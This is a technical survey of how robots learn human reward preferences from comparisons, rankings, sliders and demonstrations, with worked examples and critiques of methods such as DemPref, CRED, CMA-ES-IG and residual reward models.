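The constant ε sets how soon the robot stops asking questions. The researchers tuned it on 100 simulated people so that the robot would stop once its alignment score had levelled off. With another 100 simulated people, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This test shows that the rule works for a given cost, but it doesn't establish how many bits of information a minute of a real person's time is worth.

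Bıyık and colleagues state that stopping at this point is optimal. Their proof assumes that a question is never worth more later than it is now. This assumption holds on average for a question fixed in advance, but it can fail when the robot chooses later questions based on earlier answers.

Suppose four sets of weights are equally likely, the person never errs, and each available question separates one set from the other three. The first answer provides 0.81 bits of information on average. If each question carries a penalty of 0.85 bits, a robot following the rule would stop immediately. It would do better to continue, because later answers would provide more information, 0.92 bits with three sets left and 1 bit with two. Finding the right set would take 2.25 questions on average, for a gain of 2 bits and a total penalty of 1.91. A robot with a wider choice of pairs could avoid stopping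 too early by splitting the four sets evenly, so the rule is still a reasonable guide.

The same gap affects the decision to choose questions one at a time. The 2019 paper claimed that, with a limited number of extra questions, this approach gathers nearly as much information as the best possible sequence. In their later article, Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee, because the required property does not hold when questions depend on earlier answers. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the volume removed before rescaling, and the identical pair shows that a robot can remove a lot of volume without learning anything.

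### The cost of finding a good question

The two rules take about the same amount of computing per pair. Finding good pairs among an unlimited number of possible movements is harder. In Driver, five steering and five acceleration commands define each trajectory, so the robot has to search over 20 numbers for each pair. It must simulate every candidate to find its features, and it may settle on a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall. Participants in Palan and colleagues' study waited about 45 seconds for each question.

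Bıyık and colleagues avoided this search in most of their experiments by generating 500,000 random pairs in advance and storing their features. To choose a question, the robot scored the stored pairs, which meant computing 100 million probabilities (500,000 pairs, 100 sampled weights and two possible answers) but running no new simulations. The robot could ask only about movements in the stored set, but when the researchers searched the full range of movements in three of the tasks, information gain still beat volume removal.

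The robot can also choose a batch of questions from the same belief, so that the person doesn't have to wait after every answer. But it then chooses the later questions without knowing the earlier answers, and the highest-scoring pairs may be nearly the same. In the three-trajectory example, comparing A and C once gives 0.37 bits, but comparing them twice gives only 0.60. A good batch therefore needs varied questions as well as informative ones. Bıyık and colleagues note that batch methods developed for volume removal also work with information gain.

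Nadagouda and colleagues calculate the best pair directly instead of searching a pool. Their method, Info-Synth, represents the robot's belief about the person's ideal point as a bell-shaped distribution. It places the two options on opposite sides of the distribution's centre, so that both answers are equally likely, and along the direction in which the distribution is widest, where the robot is least certain. It then searches for the best distance between the options, which is moderate under the researchers' model of human error.

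Scoring a pool takes more computation as the number of pairs grows, whereas the computation needed to construct a pair this way does not depend on any pool. On artificial four-dimensional data, Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, and about as accurately when they were almost free of noise. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the earlier method was designed for a different model of human error.

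They also used Info-Synth to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. It gave the lowest tracking errors in all their experiments, although choosing from a pool sometimes did about as well. The method suits controller tuning because the robot can run any combination of settings. A robot arm would still have to find movements with the calculated features, and such movements may not exist.

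If the options have to come from a fixed set, replacing each calculated option with its nearest neighbour may produce a pair that points in a different direction and is much less informative. Nadagouda and colleagues instead shortlist pairs that should lose little information and score only those. In a test with 100 items in ten dimensions, their method was as accurate as scoring every pair and took less time. A method based on nearest neighbours stopped improving early.

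### Changing the scene as well as the trajectories

In some scenes, neither demonstrations nor comparisons can show how much a person cares about a feature. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot chooses the scene as well as the trajectories to compare.

CRED samples possible weights from the belief and keeps a varied subset. For each set of weights in the subset, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct, so the candidates are movements somebody might want rather than random ones. It then scores every pair of candidates by information gain.

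An outer search repeats this process in different scenes. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the scenes tried so far, then tries a new scene whose predicted score is high or uncertain. The search can move objects on a table, change the road surfaces on a delivery route or adjust the wind in a lunar lander simulation.

Tung and colleagues measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true reward over a range of feature values. With ten simulated people, CRED reached average correlations of 0.998 in the lunar lander, 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 on the delivery route. Removing either the scene search or the planning for different weights made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing scenes at random also usually worked less well, but random movements in random scenes were competitive on the delivery route. Those movements didn't have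 to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features.

In a user study, 25 people taught preferences for the tabletop and delivery tasks with six questions per task. Each person used CRED and two alternatives. One alternative used random movements in random scenes, and the other followed the robot's average estimate of the weights with some random exploration. The researchers told participants to prefer keeping the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt.

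| Median result | CRED | Random movements and scenes | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

On the tabletop task, CRED's correlation was higher than that of random movements and scenes, but not significantly so. Its other advantages were statistically significant. Six questions were enough to recover the tabletop reward quite well, but they recovered the delivery reward less well.

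The researchers set the true reward in this study by translating the instructions into numbers, such as a weight of −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. Participants never saw these numbers, so a low correlation could mean that they understood the trade-off differently. The study also doesn't show how well CRED learns preferences people already have.

Participants judged arrows drawn over simulated scenes, which a computer can rearrange automatically. With a real table, someone would have to move the objects for each question. CRED also needs more computation than methods that use a single scene, because it plans and scores a new set of trajectories for every scene it tries. Tung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest evaluating several scenes in parallel.

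### What people infer from the questions

An informative question can give a person the wrong idea of what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to put away dishes. The robot already knows where to stack them but is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative pair of trajectories might be one that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and never stacks them. The robot learns about height from the person's answer, but the person may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

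This can happen because information gain gives the robot no incentive to keep features it has already learned the same in both trajectories. Habibian and colleagues therefore model how people interpret the robot's questions. They assume people think the robot is unsure about features that differ between the trajectories and has learned the features that stay the same. The robot can then choose questions that show people what it has learned.

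A question that shows the person what the robot knows can still teach the robot little, as when both trajectories stack the dishes correctly and differ only slightly in height. Habibian and colleagues look for questions that both show what the robot has learned and draw informative answers. In their example, both trajectories stack the dishes, but one stays low throughout and the other starts high before coming down.

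Researchers used simulations, online surveys and in-person studies to compare rules for choosing the robot's questions. When questions were chosen only for information gain, people understood what the robot had learned no better than they did with random questions. Choosing questions only to reveal the robot's learning was no better than random for teaching it people's preferences. With a rule that combined both goals, the robot learned as quickly as with information gain alone and also showed people what it had learned, without needing more questions.

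People may also conclude that the robot isn't improving. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens with a linear reward. The robot looks for trajectories that have equal reward under its current estimate of the weights but very different features. Once the estimate is accurate, the person also finds these trajectories equally good, and they tend to be mediocre because the best trajectories resemble one another.

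The robot faces a trade-off between showing better trajectories and showing ones that are easier to tell apart. For example, suppose it can show any combination of features within a distance of 1 from a central point, and the best possible trajectory scores 1. Two trajectories that both score 0 can be as far as 2 apart, but two that score 0.8 can be at most 1.2 apart, and two that score 0.95 only about 0.6.

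Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, is a compromise between showing distinct options and showing good ones. It draws candidates from a cloud of feature values, groups them into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster, so that the options are reasonably distinct. The person ranks the options, and the method moves the cloud towards the ones they ranked highly, so the options tend to get better from round to round. Despite the "IG" in its name, the method relies on this clustering instead of calculating information gain.

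The researchers tested it on 100 simulated people, who each ranked four options 30 times. The table gives the alignment score averaged over all 30 rounds.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG showed better options on average in every case. It also chose questions much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds with 32 features, compared with 6.3 seconds for information gain.

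In four simulated robot tasks with four features each, CMA-ES-IG again showed better options but learned slightly less accurate weights. Dennler and colleagues conclude that its accuracy was within 0.03 of the alternatives in every task, but their average alignment scores for choosing a robot's voice differ by 0.05 (0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain). They also had people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, and report that users preferred CMA-ES-IG. For a robot with only a few features, the choice of method may therefore depend on whether accurate weights or visible progress matters more.

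## Richer answers and neural-network rewards

When a robot asks which of two trajectories is better, each answer carries at most one bit of information. A person can give more information per question by ranking several trajectories, moving a slider or comparing groups of clips. This matters most when nobody has chosen the features in advance, because a robot that learns its reward function with a neural network may need thousands of comparisons. Much recent work tries to reduce that number by giving the robot knowledge before it asks its first question.

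### Picking from more options, and ranking them

An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. Picking the best of three trajectories allows three possible answers and ranking all three allows six, so a ranking can carry more information.

| What the person does | Possible answers | Most information | Most information per trajectory watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.50 bits |
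| Picks the best of 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Picks the best of 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Ranks 3 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Ranks 5 | 120 | 6.91 bits | 1.38 bits |

Palan and colleagues compared picking the best trajectory with ranking all of them, in the driving simulator and the lunar lander. A simulated person answered 25 questions, each with three or five trajectories. The robot learned significantly faster from rankings than from picks, and it learned as well from ranking three trajectories as from picking the best of five. This fits the limits in the table, which are 2.58 bits for ranking three and 2.32 bits for picking from five. Because the person was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much longer people would take to rank trajectories than to pick one.

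Under the Plackett-Luce model, the robot treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. In the earlier example with the direct path (A), the detour (B) and the movement that stays well away from the box (C), picking B as the best raises the robot's belief in balanced weights from 50% to 62% when β is 5. Ranking all three B, A, C raises it to 96%, because a cautious person would almost never put A ahead of C.

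In this example, the ranking gives 0.42 bits, averaged over the possible answers, and a choice between A and C gives 0.37 bits. One well-chosen pair can therefore teach the robot nearly as much as a ranking of all three.

### Answering with a slider

A plain choice doesn't show how strongly the person prefers the winner. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people answer with a slider instead. It runs from −1, a strong preference for trajectory Q, to 1, a strong preference for trajectory P. They assume that people place it according to the difference in reward:

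slider position = (reward of P − reward of Q) / (α × largest reward difference)

The largest reward difference is between the trajectories this person likes most and least. The person pushes the slider all the way to one end when the reward difference between two trajectories is at least a fraction α of that largest difference, where α is at most 1.

Suppose a person with balanced weights compares A, which earns 0.92, with C, which earns 0.76. The largest difference in reward among the three trajectories is 0.36, so if α is 1, the person moves the slider 0.44 of the way towards A. On the scale from 0° (only progress matters) to 90° (only clearance matters), simply choosing A would leave every direction from 0° to 45° possible, while the slider answer leaves only 37° to 45°, even though α is unknown to the robot. A second slider answer, comparing A with B, would give the exact direction, because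 α scales both answers equally and cancels out.

People can't place a slider that precisely, so Wilde and colleagues add random noise to the position and round it to the nearest step. A slider with 21 positions could carry up to 4.4 bits of information, but much less if the person's placement varies by several steps. With three positions, the slider becomes a choice with an "about equal" option.

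Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions and error-free answers, the worst-case error is never larger with a slider than with plain choices, because every slider answer also implies a choice. The proof doesn't cover people who use the slider inconsistently, for example by becoming more generous as the session goes on.

They tested two ways of choosing the pairs, information gain and max regret. Max regret finds two plausible sets of weights that would each lead the robot into a bad mistake if the other were true, then shows the best trajectory for each. They report that the robot learned better from sliders than from plain choices in a driving simulation, and that two user studies, which included a real robot serving drinks, also suggest an advantage.

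### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which people compare groups of short clips. The software arranges the clips in a circular chart with similar movements next to each other. The person selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the behaviour they want.

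The software then turns this one answer into several labels, each recording that one clip is better than another. If the groups have eight and five clips, it draws eight pairs. It could draw all 40 possible pairs, but when the researchers tried this, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. The eight labels all come from a single judgment about the groups, which the software treats as true of every pair it draws.

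Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work tested the interface. Each person trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, once with ordinary pairs and once with groups. They had 21 minutes with each tool, in seven rounds of three minutes, and the order of the tools varied between people. Comparing the tools over equal time was fairer than comparing them over equal numbers of answers, because a group takes longer to judge than a pair.

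| Result after 21 minutes | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |
| Labels that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

People produced 87% more labels with the group interface, and seven of the ten participants trained a better robot with it. The researchers don't claim statistical significance for the difference in reward because the sample was small. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer, so the study measured how well people could convey a goal they were given.

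All of the tasks were simulated, and on six of them the researchers also used simulated people to test the method. On those six, groups that the simulated person chose led to significantly better robots than pairs did. With the same number of labels for each method, this advantage was no longer significant, and groups that an algorithm chose did significantly worse than pairs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from producing more labels in the same time.

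The choice of groups may also help. Early in training, most of Hopper's attempts end in a fall. A person who only marks standing as better than lying down will teach the robot to stand still. To teach it to move forward, they also need to compare its less obvious failures, such as crawling and lying still. But the simulated people chose their groups using the true reward, which real people don't have as a number.

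### Learning without a list of features

Hopper's reward function was a neural network rather than a short list of weighted features. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes to fit data. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training process for robots.

The network takes the robot's state and action at one moment and outputs a reward. For a simulated arm in Meta-World, a standard set of manipulation tasks, the state consists of 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. Adding up the rewards over a 50-step clip gives the clip's score. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the scores of two clips to predict which one a person will prefer. If the clips score 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person picks the second, the computer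 adjusts the network to raise that clip's score relative to the first clip's.

In each round, the robot practises with the current reward, asks people to compare clips from that practice, and uses their answers to update the reward network. It then recalculates the rewards for its past experience and continues practising.

Learning a neural-network reward takes more labels than learning a few weights, partly because the network is more flexible. One layer of Cao and colleagues' network can have 65,536 weights (256 × 256), whereas the Fetch task had three. By the earlier counting formula, learning that many weights would take more than 200,000 answers. Real training takes far fewer, because many settings of the network produce nearly the same behaviour and the robot needs only one of them.

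The robot's behaviour also changes as it learns. A network trained only on comparisons between different ways of falling over may give inaccurate scores to the first attempts at walking, so it needs new labels throughout training. These comparisons usually use clips from the robot's own practice, which may be less informative than trajectories designed to test a particular reward weight.

The table shows how many comparisons some well-known methods used. Kompatscher and colleagues give the figures for the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. The other figures are budgets that Cao and colleagues adopted from PEBBLE (2021), SURF (2022) and MRN (2022).

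| Method | Simulated task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Walking forward | Over 700 | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | People |
| PEBBLE | Walking on two legs | 500 | A program |
| PEBBLE | Pressing a button | 5,000 | A program |
| PEBBLE | Sweeping a puck into a hole | 10,000 | A program |
| SURF | Pressing a button | 2,000 | A program |
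| MRN | Pressing a button | 100 | A program |

People gave the 900 answers for the backflip in less than an hour, averaging under four seconds each. At four seconds each, 5,000 answers would take about five and a half hours. Researchers may have supplied more labels than necessary, so the label budgets for the button task only roughly indicate how much the later methods improved.

Reusing labels from other tasks can reduce the number of questions that the person teaching a new task must answer. In few-shot preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh proposed in 2022, the robot uses comparisons from earlier tasks to learn how to adapt its reward network quickly to a new one. A person or program must first label the earlier tasks, and these need to resemble the new one.

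### Correcting a rough reward

Cao and colleagues instead start with a rough reward and have the robot learn a correction from comparisons:

reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior reward stays fixed, and the correction can range from −1 to 1 at each step. For a button-pressing task, the prior might simply reward the gripper for approaching the button. The robot then starts by moving toward the button, so people can compare attempts to press it instead of random movements.

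The researchers tried three kinds of prior: a simple hand-written rule, a reward that GPT-5 wrote as code, and a reward learned from 50 demonstrations by IRL. All three helped the robot learn faster than it did with PEBBLE. With a tenth of the labels, or about 500 per task, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Robots with hand-written or GPT-5 priors still succeeded at least 85% of the time, but those with the IRL prior struggled because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

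A prior also helped when some of the labels were wrong. In one test on the button task, a program reversed a random share of the answers.

| Share of answers reversed | Success without a prior (MRN) | Success with a hand-written prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 99% |
| 15% | 2% | 46% |

The people who trained Hopper with pairs contradicted the true reward in 12.8% of their answers, so error rates in this range are realistic. But people may err mostly on close calls, and those errors probably do less harm than random reversals.

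A plausible prior can still slow learning. GPT-5's reward for a two-legged walker gave half of the maximum for standing still at the right height. The comparisons had to overcome this, and the robot learned more slowly than with a hand-written rule that rewarded only an upright posture. The researchers also reversed the hand-written prior so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour. The robot still learned to press the button every time, but it learned a door-unlocking task more slowly than with PEBBLE.

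Cao and colleagues trained a reward network on demonstrations and then kept training the same network on comparisons. On the button task, success levelled off at 20%, whereas the fixed prior with a correction reached 100%. They found that the network almost stopped changing once training switched to comparisons. This is a problem with training neural networks in stages, so it needn't affect a robot that updates a belief about a few weights.

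In one trial, five volunteers taught a simulated arm to open a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons given 20 at a time. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often with a hand-written prior than with PEBBLE. The interface showed each clip's total true reward to help with close comparisons, which may have influenced some answers.

People did not always choose the clip with the higher total, even when the totals were displayed. Cao and colleagues illustrate a kind of comparison in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened. Because people's preferences can differ from the true reward, experiments in which a program answers according to that reward cannot show whether people would like the resulting behaviour.

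The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and moving it to a goal, the arm succeeded in 95% of trials with the prior and in none with PEBBLE. On two easier tasks, the final difference was only five percentage points. A program supplied all the labels for these policies, 50 every 5,000 training steps, or 8,000 by the time of the 95% result. The real-arm tests therefore don't show that a person could teach these tasks in a reasonable time.

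### Learning features from what people explore

Another approach keeps the reward simple but learns the features from people's behaviour. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) describe one such method, CLEA, in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find items in a room. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement.

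Participants could browse up to 100 options at a time and try the interesting ones on the robot. Each did this about 73 times, averaging nine seconds per try. When the robot instead asked them to choose among three options, they took 27 seconds per answer. The researchers trained a network on both the options people tried and the ones they ignored while designing the signals, so nobody had to label the data. The network learned to give similar features to two options that someone had tried, and different features to one they had tried and one they had ignored.

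The researchers then asked 42 other people to rank signals, five at a time, and used 70% of each person's data to predict the rest. For videos and sounds, the best CLEA features predicted people's choices significantly better than features from standard methods that learn without human input. For head movements, features from an untrained network did about as well as CLEA's best.

Another experiment tested how well the robot could learn a linear reward with only eight features. The table gives the area under the alignment curve over 100 comparisons, where higher scores mean faster or more accurate learning.

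| Signal | Best CLEA version | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Sound | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Head movement | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The best version of CLEA differed for each type of signal, and someone using the method would not know in advance which to choose. People's true weights for learned features are unknown, so Dennler and colleagues used the features of each person's favourite signal as a stand-in, which may partly explain the low scores. The results suggest that browsing data can help the robot find useful features, but that the robot would still be far from knowing a person's preferences after 100 comparisons.

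### Reward models trained in advance

Some recent reward models need no new comparisons for a new task. Liang and colleagues trained one such model, ROBOMETER, on a million trajectories. It takes a video and a written instruction and estimates the robot's progress at each moment. It builds on a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text.

During training, the model also predicts which of two videos better follows an instruction. The researchers generate the answers automatically in three ways:

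- They pair a successful demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores, and mark the more successful one as better.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and mark the one that matches the instruction as better.
- They reverse part of a successful video, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and mark the original as better.

The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts that have no progress scores. Liang and colleagues tested it on recordings from six new scenes at three institutions and on existing benchmarks. On average, it ranked attempts 14% more accurately than earlier models, measured by rank correlation, and was 32% better in relative terms at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Robots that learned with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

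The automatic labels still depend on earlier human work, including demonstrations and scores that evaluators gave to robot attempts. They also carry over some flaws in the demonstrations. A hesitation halfway through a successful demonstration counts as progress, because progress is assumed to rise evenly from start to finish.

RoboReward learned from successes and validated failures, and it also needs no new labels for each task. It scores progress from 1 to 5. According to Liang and colleagues, other vision-language models helped produce its training labels. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that the model's larger version was the most accurate of 22 models on a benchmark with human-verified labels. More accurate reward models led to better robot learning in simulation and on real robots. But even small errors in the reward could affect what the robot learned, and tasks with many stages remain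 a challenge.

Some of these models need more than an instruction. Liang and colleagues point out that Robo-Dopamine, from late 2025, also needs a picture of the goal and fine-tuning on one example of each task. New models are appearing quickly, and they differ in where they get their examples of failure. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites DenseReward, which synthesises failures, and Dream2Reward, which learns from successful demonstrations.

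These models mainly learn whether a robot is completing its task, which most people would judge the same way. They have no information about how far a particular person wants the arm to stay from a laptop unless the instruction specifies it. Researchers could use such a model as the fixed prior in Cao and colleagues' method and learn a correction for the person's preferences from comparisons. The person would then need to answer questions only about how the robot should do the task, provided the model's errors are small enough for the correction to fix.

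## Using demonstrations first and comparisons second

A robot with no information about a person's reward weights uses its early questions to form a rough estimate. Palan and colleagues get that estimate from a demonstration instead, then refine it with comparisons. In their simulations, one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 questions. But a misleading demonstration can make the robot assign high probability to the wrong weights, and further answers may make the estimate worse if the reward lacks a feature the person cares about.

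### How DemPref works

Ibarz and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of teaching in 2018, for programs that play Atari games. Palan and colleagues considered that approach impractical for physical robots, because data from people controlling them is hard to get. They kept the reward to a few weighted features and called their algorithm DemPref. It works as follows:

1. The robot starts with every set of weights up to length 1 equally likely.
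2. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot updates its belief with the Boltzmann model.
3. The robot uses this belief to choose a pair of trajectories, asks which is better, and updates the belief again.
4. It repeats the third step until it has learned enough.

The 2019 version used volume removal to choose questions. Bıyık and colleagues later switched to information gain and had the robot stop asking once no question was worth the effort.

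The rationality coefficient for demonstrations sets how much weight the demonstrations get. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most experiments, and 1 for comparisons. These aren't directly comparable, because a lower coefficient can still have a large effect if the feature values are large. For a given set of features, though, lowering the demonstration coefficient keeps the starting belief broad, so a few comparison answers can override a poor demonstration.

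The earlier example had a direct path (A), a detour (B) and a movement that stays well away from the box (C). After a demonstration of B, the robot assigned a 62% probability to balanced rather than cautious weights. If the person then picks A over C, with β still at 5, that probability rises to 96%.

### What one demonstration saved

The table shows how many questions the robot needed, with and without a demonstration, to reach the same alignment score in Palan and colleagues' three simulated tasks.

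| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

The paper describes runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extending the curves.

A demonstration would probably replace fewer questions if it came from a real person. Here the demonstrations came from a planning program that searched for the trajectory with the highest reward under the true weights, so they had none of the mistakes people make when controlling a robot with a keyboard. The robot also chose its questions by volume removal, which tends to pick hard ones. With information gain, a robot without a demonstration might have needed fewer questions to catch up with one that had a demonstration.

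On the Fetch arm, three demonstrations did worse than one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating on the arm, but the demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true reward weights and didn't have to use an awkward controller. The planner's search may still have settled on mediocre movements, which is a greater risk with seven joints, but the paper doesn't report how close the demonstrations came to the best possible reward.

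Another possible explanation is that the formula for the starting belief omits the normalising sum. Without it, each demonstration pulls the belief towards the direction of its own feature values, which needn't match the person's weights. On the scale from 0° (only progress matters) to 90° (only clearance matters), the balanced person's weights lie at 37°, but the features of their best trajectory, B, lie at 45°. Three demonstrations of B pull the belief towards 45° three times as hard as one, and later answers have to counteract that pull. Even perfect demonstrations could therefore slow the second stage. Checking whether this happened on the Fetch arm would require repeating the experiment with the full formula.

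Bıyık and colleagues list the harm from extra demonstrations as a limitation of their method and leave open how many demonstrations are best. In practice, both they and Palan and colleagues found one demonstration to be a reliable choice.

### Keeping the demonstration among the options

In basic DemPref, the demonstration only shapes the starting belief. Palan and colleagues also tried a variant called iterated correction, which keeps the demonstration as one of the options. The robot shows two new trajectories alongside it, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question, so at least one option should always be reasonably good.

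The researchers tested the variant in Driver and Lunar Lander. For each task they generated 100 demonstrations and used the best and the worst by alignment score. The table shows how many questions basic DemPref needed to match the variant's result after 10.

| Starting demonstration | Driver | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
| Best of 100 | About 20 | About 15 |

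The improvement was statistically significant in every case except Lunar Lander with the best demonstration. Palan and colleagues explain this exception by noting that volume removal searches for varied options. Anything better than an already good demonstration will resemble it, so the robot is unlikely to generate a better option, whereas a poor demonstration is easier to improve on.

Some of the gain may have come from using rankings of three trajectories, which can provide more information than choices between two. The paper doesn't specify whether basic DemPref also used rankings in this test.

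### Whether the order matters

Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that a robot gains at least as much information when demonstrations come before comparisons as when they come after. Their proof splits the total into two parts:

total information = information from the demonstrations + information the answers add to it

The first part is the same in either order. For the second, a robot that has seen the demonstrations can choose questions to suit what it has learned. A robot that asks first has to choose without that knowledge, so, according to the proof, its questions can't add more than the other robot's.

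This reasoning holds for a single question, and it would hold for a longer series if the robot planned the whole series optimally. But DemPref chooses one question at a time, and the best next question may not be part of the best series.

A small example shows how the theorem can fail. Suppose a reward has three features and the robot is considering four equally likely sets of weights, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A comparison can then separate one set from the other three, or split the four into two pairs. The person answers comparisons without error, but only half their demonstrations show the movement that suits their own weights. The rest show one of the three movements that suit the other sets.

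If the robot starts with questions, the first splits the four sets of weights into two pairs, and the second separates the two sets that remain. These two questions always identify the right weights, for a total of 2 bits.

If the demonstration comes first, the robot then assigns a 50% probability to one set and about 17% to each of the other three. The most informative next question separates the most likely set from the rest, which gives 1 bit, compared with 0.92 for a two-two split. Half the time, the answer rules out the most likely set and leaves three, which one more question can't always tell apart. After the demonstration and two questions, the robot has gained 1.67 bits on average. A third question would resolve any remaining uncertainty.

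The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration before or after the comparisons. Someone who has just compared ten movements may have a clearer idea of what they want, or may be tired.

In simulation, the order made little difference. Bıyık and colleagues used four tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, and had the robot ask 15 questions. In one condition, the robot received a demonstration before the first question. In another, the researchers added the demonstration to the robot's belief about the reward function after each question, without letting it influence which questions the robot chose. The alignment score was consistently higher with the demonstration first, but the differences were small, especially on the Fetch arm. Leaving out the demonstration lowered the score much more, particularly in the first few questions.

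The researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made the differences very small. That demonstration was the best of all the stored trajectories for the simulated person, so these results show the value of a flawless demonstration. They suggest that having one matters more than when it is given.

### A starting belief that is confidently wrong

DemPref relies less on demonstrations than IRL does, because comparisons can correct the starting belief. The number of answers this takes depends on how confident the robot is in its mistaken belief. In the next table, the person's true weights are balanced, β is 5 for both kinds of teaching, and the robot uses the correct formula with the normalising sum. The clumsy demonstration is C.

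| Demonstrations | Belief in balanced weights | Expected gain from comparing A with C | Belief if the person picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.37 bits | 94% |
| One of B | 62% | 0.34 bits | 96% |
| One of C | 16% | 0.24 bits | 75% |
| Three of C | 0.6% | 0.01 bits | 10% |

One comparison answer more than offsets a single clumsy demonstration. After three clumsy demonstrations, the robot needs about three answers on average to get back to 50%, because a balanced person also picks C over A 31% of the time.

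The third column shows a less obvious danger, which is that a robot may stop asking questions because it is certain, even if it is wrong. Information gain is calculated from the robot's own belief, so if the robot is almost sure of cautious weights, the expected gain from the comparison is close to zero. If each question carried a penalty of 0.05 bits, Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule would end the session before the robot asked anything.

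### Keeping only the reliable part of the demonstrations

A demonstration can be reliable about one feature and misleading about another. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore edit the starting belief one feature at a time before the robot asks its first question.

They classify each feature as well demonstrated, underspecified or probably irrelevant to the task. Their earlier method separates the first two groups by how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, and a language model picks out the third. For someone carrying coffee, the three groups might contain distance to the laptop, distance to a person and distance to an apple on the table, respectively.

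The robot then summarises its belief about the weights as a bell-shaped distribution and edits each group:

- For well-demonstrated features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, it discards what it learned and makes the belief flat, so that only the answers to its questions determine these weights.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the belief near zero.

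Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain is higher for pairs that differ in them, and the method needs no special rule to direct questions at them.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm that carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. Ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features, and the researchers tried all 20 such combinations. They scored the learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest.

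On average, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The standard method also chose questions by information gain, but it started from the unedited demonstrations. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

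Correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method. A version that summarised the belief as a bell-shaped distribution without editing it did worse than the standard method, so the edits account for the improvement.

The method depends on sorting the features correctly. When the robot misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started the comparisons with a worse reward, which took several answers to correct. The simulation didn't include consistent errors, such as always passing too close to the laptop, which the sorting step would treat as a sign of careful demonstration.

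#### Telling people what to look at

The robot can also name the underspecified feature and ask the person to focus on it when comparing trajectories. It then assumes that the answer depends only on that feature.

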